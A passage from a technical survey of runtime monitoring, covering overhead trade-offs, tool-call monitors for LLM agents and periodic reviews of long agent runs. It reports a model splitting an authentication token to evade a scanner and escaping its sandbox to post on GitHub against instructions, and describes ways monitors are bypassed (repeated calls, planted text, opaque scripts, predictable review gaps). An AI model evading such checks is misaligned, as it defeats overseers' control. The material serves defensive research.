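This shows that the probabilities were well calibrated, but not that they separated traces that satisfied the rule from those that didn't. About half of the traces satisfied the rule, so a method that gave every trace a probability of 50 percent would also have scored close to zero. The test was also easier than real use would be, because the model learned from the same simulator that produced the test traces, the monitor knew the length of every gap, and the researchers used the complete traces to work out which command each missing event belonged to.

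Estimation can take more time than the gaps save. Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, report that the original algorithm's overhead was often more than ten times that of monitoring the events. They describe two faster versions:

- One calculates the results in advance and stores them in a table. This makes it fast during the run, but higher accuracy requires a larger table, and the possible distributions of gap lengths must be known beforehand.
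- The other tracks a limited number of random samples, called particles, that move through the model's states. Using more particles improves accuracy but takes more time and memory.

The original algorithm can also run after the program has finished, when its overhead matters less. Bartocci and Grosu add the "peek event", a low-overhead snapshot of part of the program's state at the end of a gap. The snapshot narrows down the states that the event-triggered monitor has to consider.

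Someone still has to choose the probability that justifies an alarm. With a threshold of 5 percent, the monitor in the example stays silent after the two missed events and raises an alarm at the restart. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) presents a method that turns such a model and threshold into a finite automaton that is guaranteed to raise the alarm for the right sequences of observations. The guarantee holds only relative to the model. If the server starts making files public during normal operation, which never happened in the training traces, the calculated probability will be too low.

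### Adjusting the period to the load

Medhat and colleagues adjust when the monitor runs instead of allowing gaps. In their design for cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical processes, the program stores every event in a fixed-size buffer, and the monitor runs periodically to process them. They want the runs to be evenly spaced, so that engineers can plan for them, and the buffer nearly full at each run, so that the monitor doesn't run more often than necessary.

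Running the monitor at regular intervals conflicts with making full use of its buffer. With a constant period, the buffer stays partly empty when events are infrequent and overflows when they arrive in a burst. Waking the monitor only when the buffer is full uses all the memory, but then outside events determine when the monitor runs.

One compromise is a feedback controller that chooses the next period after each run. Suppose the buffer holds 100 events and 80 arrived in the last 50-millisecond period. At that rate, the buffer will fill in 62.5 milliseconds, so the controller can lengthen the period towards that value. If the rate then quadruples, the buffer will fill in about 16 milliseconds, and an event trigger wakes the monitor early. An upper limit on the period keeps the detection delay acceptable.

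Medhat and colleagues built one conventional controller for steady event rates and four based on fuzzy logic for irregular ones. A fuzzy controller works with rules such as "if the buffer is rather full, shorten the period somewhat", and a condition can be partly true. They report results from three systems:

- In a Bluetooth payment system with irregular peaks, the controllers made the monitor's timing 2.4 times as predictable on average, while the buffer was 70 percent full.
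- In a laser beam stabiliser, they found no significant difference in response time between the systems with and without the controller.
- In a car engine, two monitors shared their memory, so one could use more of it during a burst. This prevented up to 27.5 percent of buffer overloads and made the timing up to 40 percent more predictable.

The controller spreads the monitor's work more evenly over time, but the only work it removes is the overhead of unnecessary runs. If events keep arriving faster than the monitor can process them, changing the period won't let it keep up.

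### Sampling across a network

When several devices watch different parts of a system, communication takes up part of each sampling period. Earlier work on monitoring without a central computer assumed that messages and calculations take no time. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (Bartocci, 2013) includes the longest time each step can take in its model. In every cycle, all devices read their local sensors and variables at the same time. They then take turns sending each other whatever has changed, and every device evaluates the rule on the combined data. The devices can also vote on the verdict, so two working devices can outvote a faulty third. Each device then does its ordinary work until the next cycle.

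The sum of these times is the shortest period the network can guarantee. Suppose reading takes 1 millisecond, each message 2, the evaluation 3 and the ordinary work 4. Without a vote, four devices need 1 + 4 · 2 + 3 + 4 = 16 milliseconds per cycle, and 20 devices need 48. A violation that lasts 16 milliseconds is certain to appear in a sample on the small network, but has a one in three chance on the large one. Devices that send only changes usually send fewer messages, but the schedule must still leave time for a cycle in which every device has a change to send.

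### Checking on change and on schedule

For configuration settings and file integrity, the two triggers can run side by side. A notification that a file has changed starts a check of that file, and a full check of all files runs on a schedule to catch changes whose notifications were lost.

Suppose there are 100,000 files and each check takes 1 millisecond. A full check takes 100 seconds, which is 0.12 percent of the day if it runs nightly but too long to run every minute. If 10,000 changes occur each day, checking each file when it changes takes only 10 seconds a day and finds most violations almost at once.

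Let q be the share of notifications that get lost, T the time between full checks and d the duration of a violation. If losses are independent of the schedule and the change-triggered check is fast, the combination misses a violation shorter than T with probability

q · (1 − d/T)

With q = 1 percent and a nightly full check, this gives:

| Checks | One-hour violation | Violation that persists |
|---|---|---|
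| Full check only | 95.8% missed | None missed, average delay 12 hours |
| Change-triggered only | 1% missed | 1% missed permanently |
| Both | 0.96% missed | None missed, 1% found after 12 hours on average |

The full check eventually finds lasting violations whose notifications were lost, but it rarely finds short ones. It also helps measure how reliable the notifications are, because each violation it finds without a matching notification indicates a loss. If the chance of a loss doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts, the loss rate for lasting violations is also an estimate of the rate for short ones.

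A constant q is optimistic because queues tend to overflow during bursts. Someone could exploit this to hide a change by first modifying thousands of harmless files. If the notification system can report an overflow, that report should trigger a full check immediately rather than waiting for the nightly one.

The notifications also have to be on before the first full check begins. Otherwise, if a file changes after the check has read it but before notifications start, the change will go undetected until the next full check.

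A check triggered by a change still reads only the state at the time it runs. Suppose somebody makes the secret file public for 3 seconds, and the check reads its permissions 10 seconds after the change. The notification arrives, but the file is private again by the time of the check, so the check misses the exposure. Including the new permissions in the notification avoids this. The full check also cannot recover the order of events.

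### Comparing the designs

These designs limit different parts of the overhead, and most of them pay for it with missed events or later verdicts:

| Design | What bounds the overhead | What it can miss | What the verdict means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid monitor | Nothing. The method minimises an estimate of the total. | Nothing, if the history is large enough | Exact, but up to one period late in periodic mode |
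| Controllable overhead | A target for the average, plus 1–4% for the control itself | Events while monitoring is off | Alarms are certain only for rules that stay satisfied when events are dropped |
| Controllable overhead with state estimation | The same target, plus the time for the estimation | The same events | A probability that depends on the model |
| Adaptive period | Buffer size and maximum delay limit memory and timing, but not total work | Nothing, as long as the monitor keeps up | Exact, but up to the maximum period late |
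| Networked sampling | Worst-case times for each step of the cycle | Changes that begin and end within one cycle | A verdict on the combined samples |
| Change-triggered checks with a scheduled full check | The rate of changes and the frequency of full checks | Short violations whose notifications got lost | Reliable for the state a check reads, but not for the order of events |

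## Checking an AI agent at every tool call

An AI agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model reads the task and the history so far and produces text. If the text contains a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool, adds the output to the history and runs the model again. If the text contains only an answer, the run ends. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, point out that the model's reasoning affects the outside world only through tool calls, so they treat each call as one position in the trace. The software must recognise a call before running it, and a monitor can intervene at that point without any change to the model.

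*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains why the monitor has to remember earlier calls. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but an email sent after the agent reads restricted data may leak that data. Permissions allow or forbid each action regardless of what the agent did before. An instruction in the prompt can describe the forbidden sequence, but the model may ignore it. "No external email after reading restricted data" is a temporal safety property, so a monitor can enforce it.

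### From a proposed call to a verdict

Suppose an agent may deploy a version of some software only after somebody has approved that version. Version 2.3 has approval and version 2.4 does not. The agent proposes to call a tool named *release* with the arguments "2.4" and "production". The monitor works through these steps:

1. The software holds the call back, so nothing has run yet.
2. The monitor labels the call, which means translating it into the propositions of the rule. A release to production counts as *deploy*. A release to a test server would not.
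3. The monitor finds the automaton for version 2.4, which is still in its starting state q₀, and computes that *deploy* would lead to "violated".
4. The monitor blocks the call, leaves the automaton in q₀ and sends the model an error message in place of the tool's output. For version 2.3, it would let the tool run and keep the new state.
5. Whenever a tool has run, the monitor also labels the output. A request for approval counts as *approve* only if the output shows that somebody granted it.

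*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "intercept-evaluate-commit" cycle. The monitor keeps the new state only if the call goes ahead, since otherwise its trace would contain a deployment that never happened.

One tool call can change several things at once, for example by opening a data channel and placing a record in it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, give all changes from one call the same timestamp. They warn against having a monitor process the changes as successive moments, because each would then seem to take time and the rule's time windows would drift unnoticed.

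### Refusing a call

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules for agents in a version of LTL for finite traces. Its propositions describe calls and their arguments, for example:

- CalledWith(search, {q: "foo"}): the agent called *search* with the argument "foo".
- Before(a, b): the first call of *a* came before the first call of *b*.
- WithinSteps(a, b, k): after the first call of *a*, a call of *b* follows within k calls.

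Quantifiers extend a rule to every value of a given kind in the trace, so one rule can require the agent to process every number it has retrieved. WithinSteps counts calls rather than seconds, and the rules that Elkoussy and Perez tested contain no time limits.

Their built-in propositions refer to the whole trace instead of one position in it, so a rule can mean something its writer didn't intend. For example, "Always, if the agent called *search*, then eventually it called *cite*" holds even if the only citation came before the search. To express an order, the rule has to use a proposition such as Before.

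During a run, the monitor adds the proposed call to the trace so far and looks for a bad prefix. It postpones rules that have no bad prefix, such as "the agent eventually cites a source", until the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of responding to a violation:

- *Block and warn* refuses the call and sends the model a warning. If the model's very next call is identical, the monitor treats it as a deliberate override and lets it run.
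- *Soft block* also refuses the call, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

The experiment tested seven models on 12 procedures with loops, branches and lists. The tools did simple integer arithmetic and had neutral names such as "tool_a", so the names didn't reveal the procedure. Correct solutions took 2 to 50 tool calls, and each model made 360 runs in each setting. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied. Rules about the order and number of calls make up about 73 percent of the weight.

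| Model | No intervention | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn improved five of the seven scores. Soft block gave the lowest score for three models (the article's text says four). A stricter monitor can lower compliance because the score also counts missing required calls, and a run that ends early omits many required calls. The score is therefore a poor measure of how many forbidden calls a monitor stops. Block and warn would also be a weak safeguard in deployment, since the agent can get past it by repeating the call, although Elkoussy and Perez report that models rarely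 did.

The monitor may also have blocked calls that broke no rule. Most interventions concerned rules that require either a call with certain arguments or a certain sequence of calls somewhere in the trace. Neither kind of rule has a bad prefix under the article's definition, because the required calls can always come later. The software probably applies a stricter test, which might help to explain why two good models did worse with warnings.

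Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4 percent of runs, but its compliance score was only 0.735, so checking the final answer is not enough.

### Generating a different call

A monitor can also act while the model is still writing the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which rejects a forbidden call and has the model generate another before any tool runs.

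Its rules can refer to the arguments and outputs of earlier calls and to data held by the tools. The most important building block is Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂). It means that whenever the agent calls P and condition φ₁ holds, an earlier call of P′ must satisfy condition φ₂. In symbols, with t and t′ as positions in the trace:

∀t: (call at t is P and φ₁) → ∃t′ < t: (call at t′ is P′ and φ₂)

One rule lets a shop's customer service agent look up an order only if the agent has already looked up the user by email, that lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that user. A rule that checked only the sequence of calls would let a customer log in and then read somebody else's order.

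Agent-C translates the rules and the trace, including the proposed call, into one logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once, then searches for a continuation of the trace that satisfies the rules. If none exists, the trace is a bad prefix and Agent-C discards the call.

What Agent-C does next depends on its access to the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and choose different tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. Providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all possible tokens, so Agent-C has to request a new response to the whole prompt. If it finds no permitted call within a set number of attempts, it records an error.

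Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfies the rules so far, adding a call that Agent-C returns cannot make it a bad prefix. They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a collection of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. Conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Open-weight models averaged 38 percent conformance without a monitor, 74 percent with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each action, and 82 percent with AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules.

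The proof predicts 100 percent conformance if the test applies the same rules as the monitor, so this result is little evidence that those rules capture the company's policy. The effect on usefulness is more informative. The share of tasks completed in accordance with the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5, so the agents didn't reach full conformance by giving up on tasks. Some of the increase may come from the measure itself, however, because it doesn't count tasks that an agent completes by breaking a rule.

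Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting. In one retail scenario, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though the prompt forbade it. Agent-C compared the requested payment method with the order's record and blocked the call, and the agent passed the case to a person.

### Advising on the next step

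An agent told only that a call is forbidden may keep proposing it. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) observed this with several earlier monitors and built one that also suggests what the agent should do next.

MENTOR starts from a manual written for people. One language model translates the manual into LTL formulas and conditions on arguments, and a second writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not. A program compares the formulas' verdicts with these labels, and the models make revisions where the two differ. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right, but not proof, because both models can misread the manual in the same way.

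The software then turns the formulas into a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which determines their outcomes. At each point in the game, it marks the calls that make a violation unavoidable and those that bring the agent closer to finishing. The software does this once per manual, so the monitor only looks up the marks during a run.

In an example from the paper, a company requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometres. It allows business class only if the employee has an urgent reason and no economy seats are available. An employee asks to fly business class from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason. The agent tries to book without checking the distance, so MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the check. The check returns 700 kilometres, so a flight is allowed. The agent then tries to book business class,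 and MENTOR blocks this too and suggests economy.

The trip request also requires the agent to book something eventually, a requirement that has no bad prefix. MENTOR can still enforce it because the agent has to make a special call, *done*, to end its run. The monitor can therefore check "no *done* before a confirmed booking" as it would any other rule about order. To prevent endless runs, MENTOR stops enforcing this rule after a set number of calls.

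Anand and colleagues measured the probability that all five runs of a task succeed. The table shows this probability for two closed models on the four parts of a benchmark called MANTRA, without and with MENTOR:

| Part | GPT-5.4 mini | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

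The standard errors are between 5 and 8 points, so the small gain for Haiku on retail tasks could be chance. The score of Gemma 4, an open-weight model, rose from 51 to 72 percent on the operations tasks, which is higher than either closed model scored without a monitor. Even with advice, the agents often failed at least one of five attempts, since an agent can follow a procedure and still not finish the task.

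MENTOR can give its advice as text or by changing token probabilities to rule out forbidden tool names and make helpful ones more likely. Changing the probabilities helped Llama 3.1 on MANTRA, where the model sometimes failed to act on the text. On banking tasks from another benchmark, the same model's success rate was 76 percent with text and 43 percent with changed probabilities.

### Alarms on recorded runs

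A monitor that blocks calls changes what the agent does next, so recorded runs are better for measuring coverage and false alarms. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for agent "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. On 152 labelled runs, the monitor's recall, or coverage, was 95.8 percent, and its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 89.6 percent.

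In one recorded run, the agent processed video from a moving car. It estimated the camera's motion, used that estimate to find moving objects, and then checked the format of the final result. The rules also required the agent to check the motion estimate before using it, but the agent skipped that step. Each call was permitted and the final output passed its test, so the violation was visible only in the history of calls.

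VIGIL's results depend on rules and traces that contain the relevant history. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) show what happens when that history is missing in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They replayed runs from two security benchmarks through MonPoly, an established monitor for timed rules that can refer to data. The benchmarks were AgentDojo, in which outsiders try to plant instructions in the agent's data, and STAC, in which chains of harmless-looking calls end in a harmful one. They checked the runs against five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money.

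| Recorded runs | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so every risky action caused an alarm, whether or not it was legitimate. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same result. On banking tasks, the monitor raised alarms in 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also in 79.2 percent of harmless runs.

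With these error rates, most alarms in ordinary use would be false. If 10 of 1,000 runs contained a successful attack, the monitor would flag about 7 of them, along with 290 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the general rules to select runs for human review and advise against using them to block calls.

In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7 percent it came at that call, which is still early enough for a monitor that can block calls to stop it. The remaining 29.9 percent raised no alarm. Two other monitoring programs flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly, so the misses came from the rules and the recorded data, not from a fault in MonPoly.

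### Cost beside the model's own inference

Tool calls are infrequent compared with the events that program monitors usually handle. If a model takes 2 seconds to produce each call and the monitor takes 10 microseconds to check it, then λ is 0.5 events per second and the overhead, λ · c_event, is 0.0005 percent. A monitor can therefore easily check an agent at every call, whereas the same check would be too slow to run at every event in a program that writes to a watched variable 200,000 times a second.

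A check can realistically take on the order of ten microseconds. Kekatos and colleagues report that monitoring took microseconds per event in the simulation study. Xiao and colleagues turn each rule into an automaton and report that their monitor took orders of magnitude less time per call than the competing methods they tested, including language models acting as judges.

The overhead grows when the check uses a language model. If a judge took 1 second per call in the example, it would slow the agent by 50 percent. MENTOR uses a language model only to label the task and free-text tool outputs. With GPT-4.1, the most expensive labeller that Anand and colleagues used, this cost 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per test case. Blocked calls also slow the agent because the model has to try again. If one proposed call in ten is blocked, the agent needs about 11 percent more proposals to execute the same number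 of calls, however fast the monitor is.

The simulation study used the monitor to control an agent that arranges medical evacuations (MEDEVAC). In one scenario, the agent obtains the protective marking for a medical aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then amends the cargo list, where only a free-text note mentions ammunition, and orders the crossing. The monitor must combine the marking, the location and the note to detect that the aircraft is misusing the medical emblem. In the simulated tests, no attack succeeded when the monitor combined all three kinds of evidence, but a substantial share succeeded when it used only one or two.

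Another rule from the scenario requires an aircraft to launch within an hour of an urgent casualty being reported. Suppose the report arrives at 12:00, clearance and authority to launch follow at 13:05, and the agent orders the launch at 13:10. These events happen in the right order, so a monitor that ignores time detects no violation, although the launch is ten minutes late. A timed monitor detects the delay, but blocking the launch would only make the casualty wait longer. If the agent never orders a launch, the monitor needs a timer to detect the violation.

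### Effects inside and after a call

A monitor that checks every tool call can still miss changes, because a single call can run a whole program that makes several of them. If an agent runs a script that uploads the secret file, the monitor observes only a call to *execute*. Li and colleagues state that VIGIL cannot observe computation inside an opaque script. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that bypasses the monitored email tool by writing its own function for sending email.

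One remedy is to monitor operating system events as well, such as each file a script opens and each network connection it makes. These events are much harder to label than tool calls. For instance, a connection's address doesn't show whether the recipient is an approved customer. The events are also far more frequent, so the overhead of event-triggered monitoring starts to matter again.

A sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the system, is often the simpler remedy. If scripts run without network access or passwords, they can't upload anything, and the agent has to use the monitored tools. The sandbox can also log file changes. Comparing the files before and after a call is easier, but it misses temporary changes.

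A tool call can have effects after it returns. Suppose a script starts a background program and returns at once, and the program publishes the file ten minutes later. A tool-call monitor wouldn't notice the publication when it happens. Kamath and colleagues' formal model excludes this case by assuming that tools change their data only while a call runs, and the guarantee doesn't extend to systems where that assumption is false.

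A sandbox can end every program a call has started as soon as the call returns. If the agent needs background programs, the operating system can record which program started which, so the monitor can trace a later change back to the original call. Neither method works for a job the agent has scheduled on another company's server, so the monitor may have to check the job's result periodically.

### Changes between the check and the effect

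A monitor can approve a call based on data that change before the tool acts on them. For example, Agent-C checks the payment method on record before a refund, and Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. The simulation study first tests each call on a copy of the world, which is safe only if the copy still matches the real world when the call runs.

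The risk depends on how long the gap lasts. If relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of c, the probability of at least one during a gap of length g is 1 − e^(−c·g). With one change an hour and a gap of 100 milliseconds, this is about 0.003 percent. If the agent waits 10 minutes after the check for a person to confirm the call, it rises to 15 percent. These figures don't apply if an attacker can time the change.

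Repeating the check after the confirmation shortens the gap but doesn't close it. The gap closes only if the tool itself checks the condition and carries out the action in a single operation. For example, a payment system could accept a refund only if the payment method still matches, and a deployment tool could require the exact version that somebody approved.

Blocking a later call may not undo the harm from an earlier one. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent mid-transaction can leave the system in an inconsistent state. If the agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight. For such tasks, the monitor should check the whole sequence before the first step that the system cannot undo, or developers should add a way to undo that step.

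### Mislabelled calls and outputs

Even a correct automaton gives the wrong verdict if it receives the wrong propositions. In the benchmark study, Kekatos and colleagues first identified approvals by keywords, including "ack" for "acknowledge", which also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. They also counted some tools that only read data as approvals or payments. After they corrected these errors, detection of successful AgentDojo attacks rose from 61.6 to 70.1 percent, and the share of harmless runs with an alarm fell from 31.7 to 29.3 percent.

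Language models handle free text better than keyword lists do, but they still make mistakes. Anand and colleagues found that small open-weight models labelled poorly, although one did about as well as a closed model after training on examples from GPT-4.1. Small error rates add up over a long run. If a labeller gets one output in 100 wrong and its errors are independent, a run of 50 outputs has a 39 percent chance of at least one error. One false *approve* is enough to put the deployment monitor in its final "satisfied" state.

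Some labellers output a probability, and the monitor loses information if it converts that probability to a yes or no. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe an agent about to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a 45 percent probability that the first message contains confidential information and a 25 percent probability that the second does. With a threshold of 50 percent, the monitor treats both messages as harmless and allows the call.

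The probability that at least one message is confidential is higher. It is 1 − 0.55 · 0.75, or 59 percent, if the two are independent, and anywhere from 45 to 70 percent if nothing is assumed about how they are related. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper bound that holds for every possible relationship, so the monitor would block this call. This causes more false alarms in long conversations. For example, twenty independent messages with a 3 percent risk each have a combined risk of 46 percent, but the upper bound is at least 60 percent, so the monitor would block the call.

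Their guarantee also assumes that attackers can't influence the classifier's error rate. This is a strong assumption because agents often read emails and web pages from outsiders. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checked whether a payment recipient had appeared earlier in the trace. An attacker could defeat the rule by planting a single line of text in 94 to 99 percent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working when the rule required the recipient to come from the specific lookup that was supposed to supply it. The stricter rule kept the same detection rate and raised no additional alarms on harmless runs.

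An agent can also break a rule without making a tool call, by writing a secret into its answer to the user. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it doesn't cover this. Xiao and colleagues also treat the model's answers as events and can search them for forbidden patterns. Elkoussy and Perez require every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in an earlier tool output. Their automatic check and a language model acting as judge agreed on 77.6 percent of traces. But both rejected most answers, so they would often agree by chance, and after correcting for this the agreement was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect.

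## Deciding when to inspect a long agent run

A monitor can check a tool call only against rules that somebody has written. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model that could work alone for long periods found ways around such checks during limited internal use.

In one run, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them only when its program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. In another run, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results on GitHub.

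Nobody can list every necessary rule in advance, even if somebody could write a rule against either action in hindsight. A model that keeps trying for an hour may find a case the list omits. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole trace so far, which papers on agents call the trajectory, for signs that the model is getting around a safety boundary or a user's instruction. The monitor can then pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

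Judging a sequence of actions as a whole usually takes another language model. That makes each review much slower and more expensive than one step of an automaton, so the frequency of reviews matters.

### What each review reads

Suppose an agent's run has 400 steps, each consisting of some reasoning, a tool call and its output. Reviewing the run after every 20th step takes 20 reviews instead of 400. If the reviewer reads everything since the last review, no step is skipped, but a violation can be found up to 19 steps late. For example, the reviewer doesn't see a violation at step 21 until step 40. The average delay is 9.5 steps. If the reviewer reads only the current screen, they can miss brief events. By the formula for scheduled checks, they have a 15 percent chance of detecting an event that stays on the screen for 3 steps.

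Reading every step once is not always enough to catch a violation. Suppose the agent reads a confidential file at step 15 and emails an outsider at step 30. A language model that receives only steps 21 to 40 has no record that the agent read the file. To connect the two events, it needs either notes from the earlier reviews or the whole run.

Rereading the whole run each time adds up quickly:

| Each review reads | Review after every step | Review after every 20 steps |
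|---|---|---|
| Only the new steps | 400 steps read in total | 400 |
| The whole run so far | 80,200 | 4,200 |

If each review covers only new steps, a longer interval only reduces how often the reviewer rereads the fixed material, such as the instructions and the task description. If each review covers the whole run, the longer interval reduces the total reading by a factor of 19.

The review also takes time. If it takes 10 seconds and the agent takes a step every 2 seconds, an agent that keeps working during the review takes 5 more steps before the verdict arrives, so the longest delay grows from 19 steps to 24. Making the agent wait avoids this, but 20 reviews then add 200 seconds to an 800-second run.

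With either choice, the agent can do something irreversible between two reviews, so calls that send money or publish data still need a check before they run. That check could also trigger a full review, which would then happen both on a schedule and before any irreversible step.

### Fixed and adaptive intervals

Meta uses periodic reviews for its coding agents. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) describes a system that sends the whole run so far to a language model every k steps. The model looks for departures from the user's instructions, endless loops and repeated failures to use a tool correctly. The review runs in the background and never blocks the agent. After each action, the software checks whether a review has finished and, if the review found a problem, adds corrective guidance to the agent's conversation.

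The agent recovered in 90.9 percent of the 5,194 runs with one such intervention, as judged by a language model that read the next 15 steps. In runs with several interventions, the rate was about 80 percent. Selection probably raises the first figure, because a run in which the guidance fails is likely to get a second intervention and no longer count as a single-intervention run. Both figures also exclude every run in which the reviewer missed the problem, so they don't measure how often the reviewer catches problems.

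Better evidence that the system helps comes from a 15-day experiment in which it was active for half of the live traffic. That half had significantly fewer tool failures, used fewer tokens and needed fewer interventions from engineers.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ask in *Cadence* whether any fixed interval suits all runs. They gave a coding agent 300 bug-fixing tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Without a monitor, it solved 145 and failed 155. They repeated the tasks with a reviewer that gave advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. The agent solved 23.9 percent of the tasks it had failed before when reviewed every 3 steps, and 14.2 percent when reviewed every 15. At every interval, it solved at least 88 percent of the tasks it had solved before.

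Some of these changes are due to chance, since an agent repeating a task without a monitor also sometimes gets a different result. But chance doesn't easily explain why the failed tasks did better with more frequent reviews. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent needs frequent reviews when it is struggling, but that they mostly waste tokens when it is doing well.

Their system, Cadence, therefore adjusts the interval as the run proceeds:

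1. The first review takes place when the agent proposes its fifth step, before the action runs.
2. A language model reads the steps since the last review, the proposed action and the recent guidance.
3. If the agent is roughly on track, the action runs and the agent receives some advice. The interval grows by 2 steps, up to a maximum of 20.
4. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the software discards the proposed step and has the agent generate another. The interval returns to 5.

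An agent that stays on track gets reviews at steps 5, 12, 21, 32, 45, 60, 77 and 96, and then every 20 steps. That makes 23 reviews over 400 steps, compared with 80 at a fixed interval of 5 steps. If the review at step 45 discards a step, the next review comes at step 50.

The main comparison used mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its model and GPT-5.2 as the reviewer. The fixed schedules that give only advice are a version of Wink in which the agent waits for each review, so the comparison did not test Meta's own system.

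| Reviews | Can discard a step | Tasks solved | Reviews per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.0% | – | 1.42 million |
| Every 3 steps | No | 33.3% | 20.8 | 2.38 million |
| Every 5 steps | No | 34.0% | 10.1 | 1.75 million |
| Every 7 steps | No | 26.3% | 6.0 | 1.33 million |
| Every 3 steps | Yes | 45.7% | 12.5 | 1.18 million |
| Every 5 steps | Yes | 42.0% | 8.0 | 1.20 million |
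| Every 7 steps | Yes | 33.3% | 5.1 | 1.03 million |
| Adaptive | Yes | 42.3% | 5.9 | 1.03 million |

The adaptive monitor solved 8.3 percentage points more tasks than the best schedule that only gave advice. But nearly all of that gain seems to come from the monitor's power to discard a step. With the same power, a fixed interval of 5 did almost as well as the adaptive schedule, and an interval of 3 did slightly better, although that difference was not statistically significant. The adaptive schedule used about a quarter fewer reviews and 15 percent fewer tokens than the fixed interval of 5. The best argument for adapting is the comparison with a fixed interval of 7, which used about as many tokens as the adaptive schedule but solved 9 percentage points fewer tasks.

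The results also depend on the settings. When the interval grew by 6 steps instead of 2 after each good review, the share of tasks solved fell from 42.3 to 34 percent.

A review interval measured in steps can also cover more activity than expected. On Moatless, another coding agent in the study, one step can contain several tool calls. Wang and colleagues examined 284 failed runs across both agents and found that 23, all on Moatless, ended before the first review. They suggest counting tool calls as well as steps.

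LivePlan starts a review when a run matches a known pattern, such as a loop. In a preliminary test, 35 of the 152 failed runs never triggered a review. In those runs the agent had typically changed the wrong piece of code or repaired only part of the bug, which produces no unusual sequence of actions.

All these results measure how many bugs the agents fixed, not how many violations the reviewers caught. The adaptive schedule also has a weakness for safety monitoring if the agent reacts to it. The schedule leaves the longest gaps between reviews after good behaviour, and the agent can work out from the guidance it receives when the next review is due. After eight good reviews in a row, the agent can take 19 steps before anybody reads them.

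### Waking the reader when the screen changes

Agents that operate a computer through its screen can miss changes that happen between screenshots. Most take a screenshot, decide what to do, act, wait for a fixed time and take the next screenshot. If a dialog box appears while the model is still reasoning, the agent's next click may land on the wrong thing.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, replace the fixed wait with a combination of triggers. Their system, NightWatch, decides when the agent itself should look, and is not a safety monitor. But a reviewer that is too expensive to run on every frame could use the same method:

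- A simple program compares ten frames a second and ignores tiny changes such as a blinking cursor.
- When enough of the screen has changed, a small model answers fixed questions about it, such as whether a dialog box has appeared or the target of the next click has moved.
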